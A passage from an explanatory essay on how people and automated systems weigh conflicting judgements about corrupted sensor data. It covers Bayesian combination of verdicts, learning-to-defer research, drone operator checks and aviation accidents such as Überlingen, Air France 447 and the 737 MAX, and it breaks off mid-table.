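The improvement is probably known less precisely than these figures suggest. Engineers could already see CoreSec's answer when they decided the true cause of each incident, and Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge that they ran no blinded evaluation. They also have not yet run the old program on the same incidents. The paper counts up to about 7,000 false positives in three years but only about four "misattributions" a year, so the two terms must cover very different things or depend on very different amounts of checking. Still, bias from seeing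 CoreSec's answer is unlikely to explain all of so large a fall, from around 20% to below 1%, and customer complaints about wrong attributions fell by 40%.

The risk from automatic repairs is a better reason to abstain than the time engineers lose to wrong answers. A program acting on a wrong guess may take a healthy switch out of service while the faulty one keeps running. Engineers told the developers that a confident wrong answer takes them about 20 minutes to disprove, but that alone would not justify abstaining. If finding a fault from scratch takes an hour, guesses that are right half the time reduce the average to 40 minutes, because a right guess takes no time and a wrong one brings the total to 80 minutes.

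The developers also had to remove some evidence that looked independent. Health summaries from neighbouring services drew indirectly on CoreSec's earlier conclusions. After CoreSec blamed a switch, those summaries could seem to confirm that the same switch had caused the next incident, and in some cases this hid unrelated faults for hours. The summaries also arrived 18 minutes late on average, after the time for a decision had passed. Waiting for them would have delayed the answer and made it worse.

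### When waiting is worth it

Waiting makes sense when the system can stay safe without knowing whether the data is correct. A data-centre network has many routes between any two machines, so most traffic can go around a faulty switch while engineers look for it. An aircraft approaching a runway can climb away and try again. A car heading towards a person must slow down before it can safely wait.

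The second source should also be quick to check and should not share the suspected error. A heart tracing takes minutes and does not depend on the blood sample. Taking three readings from the same vane during the same gust is even quicker, but it adds little because all three could share the same error.

The wait must also fit the time budget:

time to get the answer + time to act on it < time budget.

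At full braking, the car in Tempe needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles per hour. When the software first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact, it could have spent a second checking and still had more than twice the time it needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not have stopped in time even without a check. The suppression rule applied the check only once the situation had become an emergency, when a second's delay mattered most. In missile warning, too, waiting for another sensor can use up much of the time left for a decision.

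Sometimes the system can take a small, reversible step while it checks the data. A car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared during a one-second check slows by almost 7 miles per hour. That leaves it less speed to lose if the alarm is true. If the alarm is false, the passengers feel a tug and the car speeds up again. The step must be safe whether or not the alarm is true, so the software would also have to know whether another car is following too closely.

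## Weighing the two judgements against each other

People in a cockpit or control room rarely have time to calculate what to do when an operator and a machine disagree about a reading. Designers do have time, and the calculation can help them decide in advance when each judgement should count.

### Combining two verdicts

The calculation starts with the prior odds, the chance that the data are corrupted divided by the chance that they are sound, before anyone has checked them. Each verdict then multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that verdict when the data are corrupted divided by its probability when they are sound:

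odds of corruption = prior odds × machine's likelihood ratio × person's likelihood ratio.

In the base-rate example in the first section, corruption affects 1 decision in 1,000, and the machine flags 99% of corrupted data and 1% of sound data. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99, which raises the probability of corruption to about 9%. Suppose a person also examines the data, and judges 60% of corrupted data and 5% of sound data to be corrupted. The person's judgement that the data are corrupted has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and their judgement that the data are sound has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42.

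| Machine | Person | Odds of corruption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Doubts | 1/999 × 99 × 12 = 1.19 | 54% |
| Alarm | Trusts | 1/999 × 99 × 0.42 = 0.042 | 4% |
| Silent | Doubts | 1/999 × 0.0101 × 12 = 0.00012 | 0.012% |
| Silent | Trusts | 1/999 × 0.0101 × 0.42 = 0.000004 | 0.0004% |

The person is much less accurate than the machine, but their judgement still changes the probability of corruption considerably once the alarm has sounded. When the machine is silent, the person's doubt matters little because this machine misses only 1% of corrupted data. The doubt matters more for a fault the machine cannot detect, such as two sensors frozen at the same angle, because the machine's silence then gives almost no information. In that case, the person's doubt puts the probability of corruption at about 1.2%, a hundred times the figure in the table.

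### When to discard data that are probably sound

The right decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of corruption, D the cost of discarding sound data and U the cost of using corrupted data. Discarding costs (1 − p)D on average and using costs pU, so discarding is cheaper when

p > D/(D + U).

If using corrupted data is fifty times as harmful as discarding sound data, the data should be discarded when the probability of corruption is above 1/51, or about 2%. When the machine raises an alarm and the person disagrees, that probability is 4%, so the data should be discarded even though they are 96% likely to be sound. The person cannot change the decision, because the probability is above 2% whatever they say. If using corrupted data is only ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the decision depends on the person's judgement.

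The next table compares four fixed rules over a million decisions, with costs in multiples of D.

| Discard the data when | Sound data discarded | Corrupted data used | Cost if U = 10D | Cost if U = 50D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Both call them corrupted | 500 | 406 | 4,560 | 20,800 |
| The machine raises an alarm | 9,990 | 10 | 10,090 | 10,490 |
| Either calls them corrupted | 59,440 | 4 | 59,480 | 59,640 |

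Requiring agreement produces the lowest loss when U is 10D, but twice the loss of following the machine when U is 50D. Letting either side discard the data produces the highest loss in both columns, even though it sounds cautious, because the person wrongly rejects 5% of nearly a million sound readings, or about 50,000.

These losses can change during a single flight. A pilot with three working airspeed sources loses little by discarding one, so D and the threshold are both low. Discarding the last source is far more harmful, and the same alarm may no longer justify it. The formula also allows only two choices, although waiting for better evidence can be less harmful than either.

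### Where the calculation fails

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the machine and the person make mistakes independently, but they often don't, because they read the same source. Suppose turbulence makes some uncorrupted readings look odd to both, so that the person doubts 40% of the uncorrupted readings that set off a false alarm, instead of 5%. The person's doubt now has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the probability that a reading is corrupted when both doubt it is 13%, not 54%.

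*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns that in research, people and AI may agree only because they have drawn on the same publications, data and accepted ideas.

The two judgements can also be dependent because the person sees the machine's verdict first. Suppose the person repeats the alarm half the time without looking at the data, and judges the data properly the other half. If they agree with the alarm, the probability that it is correct is again only about 13%. If they disagree, the probability still falls to 4%, as before, because they disagree only after looking at the data. An operator prone to automation bias can therefore provide useful evidence by disagreeing, even if their agreement adds little.

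The error rates may be unknown, especially for rare faults. If a check has caught all 20 known examples of a fault, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Nobody can estimate a detection rate from experience for a fault that has happened once in 28 million flight hours, like the one on Qantas flight 72.

An error in the base rate can reverse the decision. If corruption affects 1 decision in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability of corruption after an alarm is 11% when the person agrees and 0.4% when they disagree. With the threshold at 2%, the person's verdict then determines what happens to the data, although it made no difference at 1 in 1,000. A designer who doesn't know which base rate is right cannot use this calculation to decide whether the person should be able to overrule the machine.

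Each side's stated confidence can replace these rates only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that claims made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time when claiming 99% confidence overstates the odds elevenfold, as 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

A calibrated score can mislead if the proportion of corrupted readings changes. Suppose a detector was trained on examples, half of them corrupted, and gives a reading a score of 0.93. In the training data, that score means the odds of corruption are about 13 to 1. Where only 1 reading in 1,000 is corrupted, the same evidence implies a 1.3% probability of corruption.

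People also misjudge how reliable their aids are. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Those told that it was 60% or 75% reliable underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, people sorted shapes with advice from a program. When aids of different reliability appeared in random order, performance depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was right. This suggests that people find it hard to keep track of several sources and weight each appropriately.

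### Programs that choose who decides

In *learning to defer*, a program learns from past cases when to answer itself and when to pass a case to a person. Let x be the case, y the right answer, h(x) the program's answer and m the person's. A second part of the program, r(x), equals 0 when the program answers and 1 when it defers. Training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

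where each square bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first term counts the program's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The best rule is to defer whenever

probability that the person is right ≥ probability of the program's most likely answer.

If the program is 70% sure that a reading is sound, and people are right about 80% of readings like it, the program should defer to the person.

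Training methods that need a smooth measure of error cannot minimise a count of mistakes directly, so designers use a substitute measure. The program has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferring to the person. Training raises the output for the right answer, and raises the deferral output on examples that the person got right. The program takes whichever option has the highest output.

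This basic objective is a poor fit for data integrity because it treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. In the worked example, the machine makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, almost all of them false alarms. A program that labels everything sound makes only 1,000, so it scores better on this objective even though it never catches anything. A designer would have to replace the count of mistakes with the costs D and U, and add the cost of the person's time. Learning to defer also chooses between the two judgements instead of combining them, so whenever the program defers, the decision doesn't use its evidence.

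The person's reliability can change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false-alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. The paper presents a version of learning to defer that accounts for when in a session a case arrives and the person's recent performance.

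Mou and colleagues tested the new method on everyday photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The standard method got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the images right, depending on the annotator, and the new one got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though there were only 200 answers from each and the smallest gain could have been chance. The new method also did better in a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week, but the researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make differences between the methods easier to see.

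Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Information on the person's recent answers added at most 0.36 percentage points when the pattern held, and somewhat more when the person suddenly did worse than usual. The program gets this information only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired operator, it may not detect when the operator has recovered.

Studies in this field often simulate the people, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used actual radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI advice 92.3%. Standard learning to defer, in which a program gives each case to either the AI or a radiologist, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the program could also pass a case to a radiologist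 along with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

There is reason to be cautious about the size of that gain. The program did equally well without the image or the AI's output, when its only input was which of 14 conditions the question was about. It could then only pick one of the three options for each condition, so the gain must come from large differences in how well the options handle particular conditions. The experimenters also had to pool different radiologists' answers into one imaginary expert. On two larger sets of X-rays, standard learning to defer did beat both the AI and the radiologists, and the third option did better still. In those tests, however, the researchers simulated both the AI and the radiologists' use of its advice.

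Such calculations usually assume that a person will judge a deferred case as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the 2025 experiment described earlier, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. When the AI would have been wrong, the clinicians usually saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of a prediction.

| Difficult predictions | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
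|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral did not mean the AI had classified the patient as healthy. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the effect was much weaker among clinicians who had used such tools at work, although the experiment was too small to test that difference. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, concludes that deferral shifts error rather than removing it. Similarly, a pilot told that a system cannot assess the airspeed might assume it has found no fault.

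### Scheduling a drone operator's checks

A program that learns to defer decides case by case, so a careful forger may give it no reason to defer by keeping each false reading close to the expected one. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues therefore had a program plan a drone's route and the operator's position checks together, before any sign of trouble. The same Duke University group ran the study in which volunteers compared drones' camera pictures with the map.

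They modelled the flight as a *stochastic game*, in which players take turns and some outcomes depend on chance. The model tracks the drone's estimated position and its true position. On each turn the drone moves one square in one of eight directions. The adversary can push the true movement to a neighbouring direction, so a drone steering north may go north-west or north-east. Automated checks would easily detect larger deviations. At a check, the operator compares the camera picture with the map and succeeds with a probability that depends on both positions.

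The drone couldn't use an ordinary solution to this game, because its moves would depend on its true position, which it doesn't know. Elfar and colleagues therefore changed the order of play. The drone first makes all its moves up to the next check, updating only its believed position. The adversary then makes its matching moves, which determine the true position, so the drone's route cannot depend on them. The program searches for the route with the best guaranteed chance of avoiding hazards and reaching a successful check, whatever the adversary does.

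To estimate an operator's chance of success, the researchers asked people to rate how similar pairs of places looked, and trained a program to predict the ratings. If two places have a predicted similarity of 0.3, an operator whose map shows one and whose camera shows the other has an estimated 70% chance of noticing. Besides choosing when to ask the operator, the planner can therefore improve the operator's evidence by routing the drone through places that look unlike anywhere the adversary could divert it to.

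The researchers tried the method on a map of 10 by 10 squares. The longer the drone flew before a check, the lower the guaranteed chance that the operator would judge its position correctly. A longer flight gives the adversary more possible sequences of moves, and some may lead somewhere that looks right. With three choices per move, there are 729 sequences after six moves. Checking after six moves kept the detour relatively short and gave nearly the same guaranteed accuracy as checking after seven or eight. Against the worst possible attack, the drone needed more than four checks over the mission to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target.

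Planning took under three seconds when the check came after three moves but about an hour and a half when it came after eight, so the longer plans would have to be computed before take-off. The guarantees also depend on the generous assumptions that the adversary cannot attack before the first check and that repeated checks and a heavy workload do not affect the operator's accuracy. In the model, a successful check also gives the drone its true position, whereas an operator who notices a mismatch may know only that the map is wrong.

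Participants compared still pictures rather than flying missions with the schedule. They chose which of two places was less likely to be mistaken for the target. Those with enough time tended to choose places that the drone might reach on the safer route, as the method predicted. Those under severe time pressure showed no preference, and explained that they had looked at only one of the two pictures.

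### Do the two together beat the better one?

A person and a machine together could outperform either alone, but in experiments they often don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

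People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average result with AI was better than about 70% of the results without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On the same assumption, the average combined result was better than only about 36% of the better partner's results. An earlier analysis by the same group, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss was not apparent when the earlier analysis included only experiments from 2022 and 2023, but the new results do not suggest that the problem has gone away.

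The comparison with the better partner is demanding because researchers identify that partner after seeing both scores, while an operator has to choose beforehand. This slightly overstates the better partner's performance when the scores are close. The comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. AI programs selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. The loss remains despite these limitations, but its size in any particular control room could be very different.

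Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Their earlier analysis found that combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better alone and worsen them when the AI was. This fits the face-matching experiment, in which people using an aid that was right 92% of the time reached only 79% accuracy because they kept rejecting its correct advice.

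In most of these experiments, people had to combine the two judgements in their heads, but a formula can do better. In the worked example, if U is 10D, discarding data only when the person and the machine both call them corrupted leads to less than half the loss of following the machine. If U is 50D, the best policy is to follow the machine alone, and combining the judgements gains nothing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. To do this in practice, a designer would have to record the person's verdict before showing them the machine's.

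Berger and colleagues also looked at why people do badly when they combine the judgements themselves. They re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where the AI explained its advice, the person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone if people got this feedback (g = 0.30) and worse if they didn't (g = −0.31). The first figure comes from only 24 results and could be due to chance. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments might explain the pattern.

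When data corruption is rare, operators get little feedback on their judgements. A pilot who discards a suspect reading may never learn whether it was sound, and may see only one real case of corruption in a career. Pilots can get more practice in simulators, but they can also learn the wrong base rate there. If half the alarms in training are true, a pilot may learn to recognise corrupted data well and still trust alarms too much in an aircraft where only 9% of alarms are true.

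## Who has the final say in the cockpit

A pilot with only seconds to act cannot estimate how likely a warning is to be true, so regulators and designers decide in advance who has final authority. Pilots must obey some systems. Others switch off when they reject their data, leaving the pilot to fly. A few keep acting on the data until the pilot stops them. Accidents have exposed a different weakness in each arrangement.

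### Obeying the machine

Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. It repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It first alerts the crew to traffic and issues a command to manoeuvre only if the danger grows. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

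In 2002, the rules did not make clear what pilots should do if an air traffic controller ordered the opposite of what their collision avoidance system advised. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the accident from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

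One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, along with a third on a different screen and radio frequency. His colleague was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres and the visual conflict alert on his display. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

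| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's co-pilot points out the order to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
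| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. It was dark, and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots, so neither crew could have avoided the collision by eye.

The Tupolev crew trusted the controller, although some of his information was wrong. He told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but it was on their left, where their TCAS display showed it. The co-pilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no assigned role on that flight and nobody took up his objection. The controller's instruction came only seven seconds before the TCAS one, but BFU concluded that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first.

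Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS ordered | Descends, as TCAS ordered | The aircraft move apart |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Stays at 36,000 feet | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | Descends, as TCAS ordered | Collision |

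The 1,100-foot figure is an estimate that assumes the Tupolev would have descended exactly as it did. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different authority. A rule that all crews follow prevents this whichever authority it favours, much as a rule about which side of the road to drive on prevents crashes whether the side is left or right.

There are also good reasons to favour TCAS. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot looking for the other aircraft may also identify the wrong one. A crew that receives a TCAS command can expect the other crew to receive the opposite one, whereas the controller's order to the Tupolev had no effect on what the Boeing's pilots were doing.

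The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although the crew's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller said. Eurocontrol (2003), the European air traffic organisation, reported that an amendment to the international procedures had reinforced this instruction. The current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

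The rule applies only once TCAS has issued a command, so only one authority is in charge at any moment. Until then the pilot must obey the controller, and Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises crews who manoeuvred based on a traffic announcement alone. According to *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*, once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from others.

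Pilots have made the same mistake in other encounters. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published in the month of the Überlingen accident, describes a Boeing 737 pilot who kept descending on a controller's instruction while TCAS ordered a climb. The pilot of the other aircraft, an ATR 72, obeyed a TCAS order to descend and had to go so low that the ATR came into conflict with a third aircraft about 2,000 feet below the ATR's original level. If both pilots had obeyed TCAS, each would have needed to move only 300 feet. The journalist David Learmount reports another case, in which a Boeing 767 pilot climbed on a controller's instruction, against a TCAS order to descend, and passed an Airbus A319 with a 400-foot vertical gap.

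The rule's weakness is that pilots must also obey false commands. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft transmits, so a faulty altimeter in one aircraft can produce a wrong command in another. In the Oxford simulator experiment described earlier, pilots obeyed several false commands before they reduced the system's alert level. But a needless 300-foot deviation rarely does harm, so regulators can accept this error to avoid another collision like the one at Überlingen.

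### False terrain warnings

Pilots must also obey terrain warnings, and GPS spoofing has made them much less reliable. European operating rules require the pilot flying to take corrective action immediately when the ground proximity warning system detects that the aircraft is too close to the ground. The system's older functions use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below. A newer look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and typically warns 30 to 60 seconds before a possible impact.

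The look-ahead function usually takes the aircraft's position from GPS. False signals can make the system place the aircraft next to a mountain that is hundreds of kilometres away, or calculate the wrong altitude. The system may then issue a "pull up" warning over flat land or the sea. Some receivers do not recover after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, so the false warnings can continue until the approach to the destination.

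Spoofing of airliners became common in the Middle East in the second half of 2023. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated in *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that the number of affected flights rose from about 300 a day in early 2024 to about 1,500 a day by that summer, and it counted some 41,000 in one month. The airline association IATA reported a 500% rise in spoofing incidents between 2023 and 2024. These figures do not measure how often crews received false terrain warnings, because a spoofed flight might have several or none.

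A crew can sometimes be sure that a terrain warning is false. Mount Everest is about 29,000 feet high, so an aircraft at 37,000 feet cannot be about to hit a mountain. The crew can check their altitude with the barometric altimeter, which does not use GPS. On an approach through cloud in the mountains, they have no such proof, even if the system has been giving false warnings all day.

EASA's bulletin on satellite navigation interference, revised in 2024, lists false terrain warnings among the known effects, but it is advisory and does not remove pilots' duty to respond to a warning. Boeing's standard procedure allows pilots to treat a terrain warning as a caution and continue the approach only if they can see, in daylight and clear weather, that there is no hazard.

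The formula from the previous section shows why the exception is so narrow. If ignoring a true warning is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless climb, the crew should obey whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds about 1 in 10,000. They should therefore obey even if they know that 999 out of 1,000 such warnings are false. To justify ignoring one, they need evidence that the danger is almost impossible, such as their altitude in cruise or a clear view of the ground.

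Crews can also inhibit the look-ahead function if their aircraft's procedures allow it. This stops the false warnings and leaves the radio-altimeter functions working. But a radio altimeter measures only the distance to the ground directly below, so it may give very little notice of a steep mountainside. Crews who inhibit the function in cruise also have to remember to restore it before descending, and restoring it helps only if the GPS position is reliable again.

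OPSGROUP warned that repeated false alarms could lead crews to ignore a true one. An accident before the current wave of spoofing shows how this can happen. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. According to the Indonesian investigators, the first terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact. The pilot assumed that the terrain database was at fault and switched the warnings off. Simulations showed that the crew could have cleared the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning.

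Spoofing can also make one compulsory warning override another. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS. If TCAS correctly orders a descent while a false terrain warning orders the crew to pull up, a crew following the ranking will climb towards the other aircraft. This ranking makes sense when all the warnings are true, because the ground is certain to be there and the other aircraft may still turn away. It was not designed for false signals that affect only one of the warnings.

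### Handing control back

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual stall protection. Rejecting the data was correct, but it meant that two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and in turbulence, without a reliable airspeed, while the captain was on his rest break.

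According to the final report (2012) by France's BEA, valid speed readings returned to the captain's display after about half a minute and to the standby instrument within a minute. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise in a similar way and landed safely. The aircraft had been flying steadily before the autopilot disconnected, so keeping roughly the same pitch and engine power would have been enough. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

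The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, because the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data that would have kept it on. The angle-of-attack vanes need enough airflow to line up with, so the computers treated the vanes' readings as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings. But air was now meeting the speed probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was moving much faster.

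This reversed the usual meaning of the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the computers treated the vane readings as valid again and the warning returned. When he raised the nose, the warning could stop. A pilot who judged his actions by the sound would have learned to raise the nose, which was the wrong response. The BEA could not establish how much this reversal influenced the crew, who had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of valid warning. It recommended that EASA review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds, and asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack.

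The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. For much of that time the pilots had enough altitude to recover, so their main difficulty was working out what was happening.

On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, overturning their 2023 acquittal, as CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) reports. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Lawyers for the families had argued that the companies knew about the problem with the probes and that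 the pilots had not been trained to handle it at high altitude. Both companies blamed pilot error.

The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account of how the crew handled the aircraft, although the court was deciding legal blame, which accident investigators do not assign. MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) reports that both companies intended to appeal, so the verdict may not be final. If the verdict stands, a company that designs or operates a system that hands control back to pilots could be liable for leaving them unprepared to take it.

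### How well people take over

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take over more slowly when a machine has been doing more of the work. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students had to prevent collisions. For half of them, the program highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the program resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the program missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve.

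Students whose program normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed. More automation therefore slowed them down, but it did not clearly make them fail more often, since the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The students who only had highlighting stayed involved but raised more false alarms.

Twelve seconds may matter little to a controller who sees a conflict several minutes ahead, but at Überlingen it would have been a third of the time between the first TCAS command and the collision.

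The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had just reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual for them. They were more likely to resolve one when they had reported more trust than usual, although an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may sometimes mean that a person has learned to predict when the automation will fail. Because these results are mixed, designers cannot yet use an operator's reported trust to decide when a hand-back is safe.

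The experiment differs from Air France 447 in several ways. The students were not professionals, and the program gave no sign that it had missed a conflict, so the delay includes the time they took to notice the miss. The pilots of flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected but, unlike the students, had to diagnose the reason while controlling an aircraft. The 12.1-second delay is evidence that automation can slow people down, but it does not predict how long a pilot would take.

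### Stall warnings after an airspeed failure

A pilot who has just taken over may also have to decide whether the remaining warnings are true. In June 2019, a British Airways Boeing 747 flying from London to Phoenix developed unreliable airspeed readings at the top of its climb, which set off both overspeed and stall warnings. The crew followed the procedures for both unreliable airspeed and a stall. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the stall procedure was not required. It believed that a faulty air data computer was the cause, although nobody could reproduce the fault. AeroInside's *British Airways B744 near London on Jun 9th 2019* describes how a wrong Mach number can set off a stall warning at a safe speed.

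The 747 crew followed a false stall warning, while the crew of flight 447 failed to respond to a real one. At cruising altitude, following a false warning is much safer than ignoring a real one, because an aircraft that lowers its nose loses some height but has plenty to spare. Near the ground, both lowering the nose and ignoring a real stall are riskier.

On 6 July 2026, the crew of a British Airways Airbus A320 approaching Heathrow dealt with an air data failure at low altitude. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* identifies the flight as BA919. According to the AAIB's brief initial notification, carried in BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, an air data reference unit failed and triggered a stall warning. The crew flew in Alternate Law and declared an urgency. A second stall warning followed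 at 3,000 feet, "with possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded the urgency to a mayday. The aircraft landed without further incident.

The notification attributes the first warning to the failed unit, which suggests the warning was false. It does not establish whether the second warning was true or whether the aircraft ever came close to stalling. The crew could not safely assume the second warning was false just because the first probably was. The aircraft was easier to stall than usual because Alternate Law has fewer automatic protections.

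### A machine that keeps acting

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack was high, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

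If the pilot moved the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control column, MCAS stopped. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. A single false value could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again after each correction. The pilot could end the cycle by switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches. However, Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

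On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain corrected it each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and reached their destination.

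After this accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian preliminary report (2019) gives the stabiliser's position in trim units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Time after MCAS first activated | Event | Trim afterwards |
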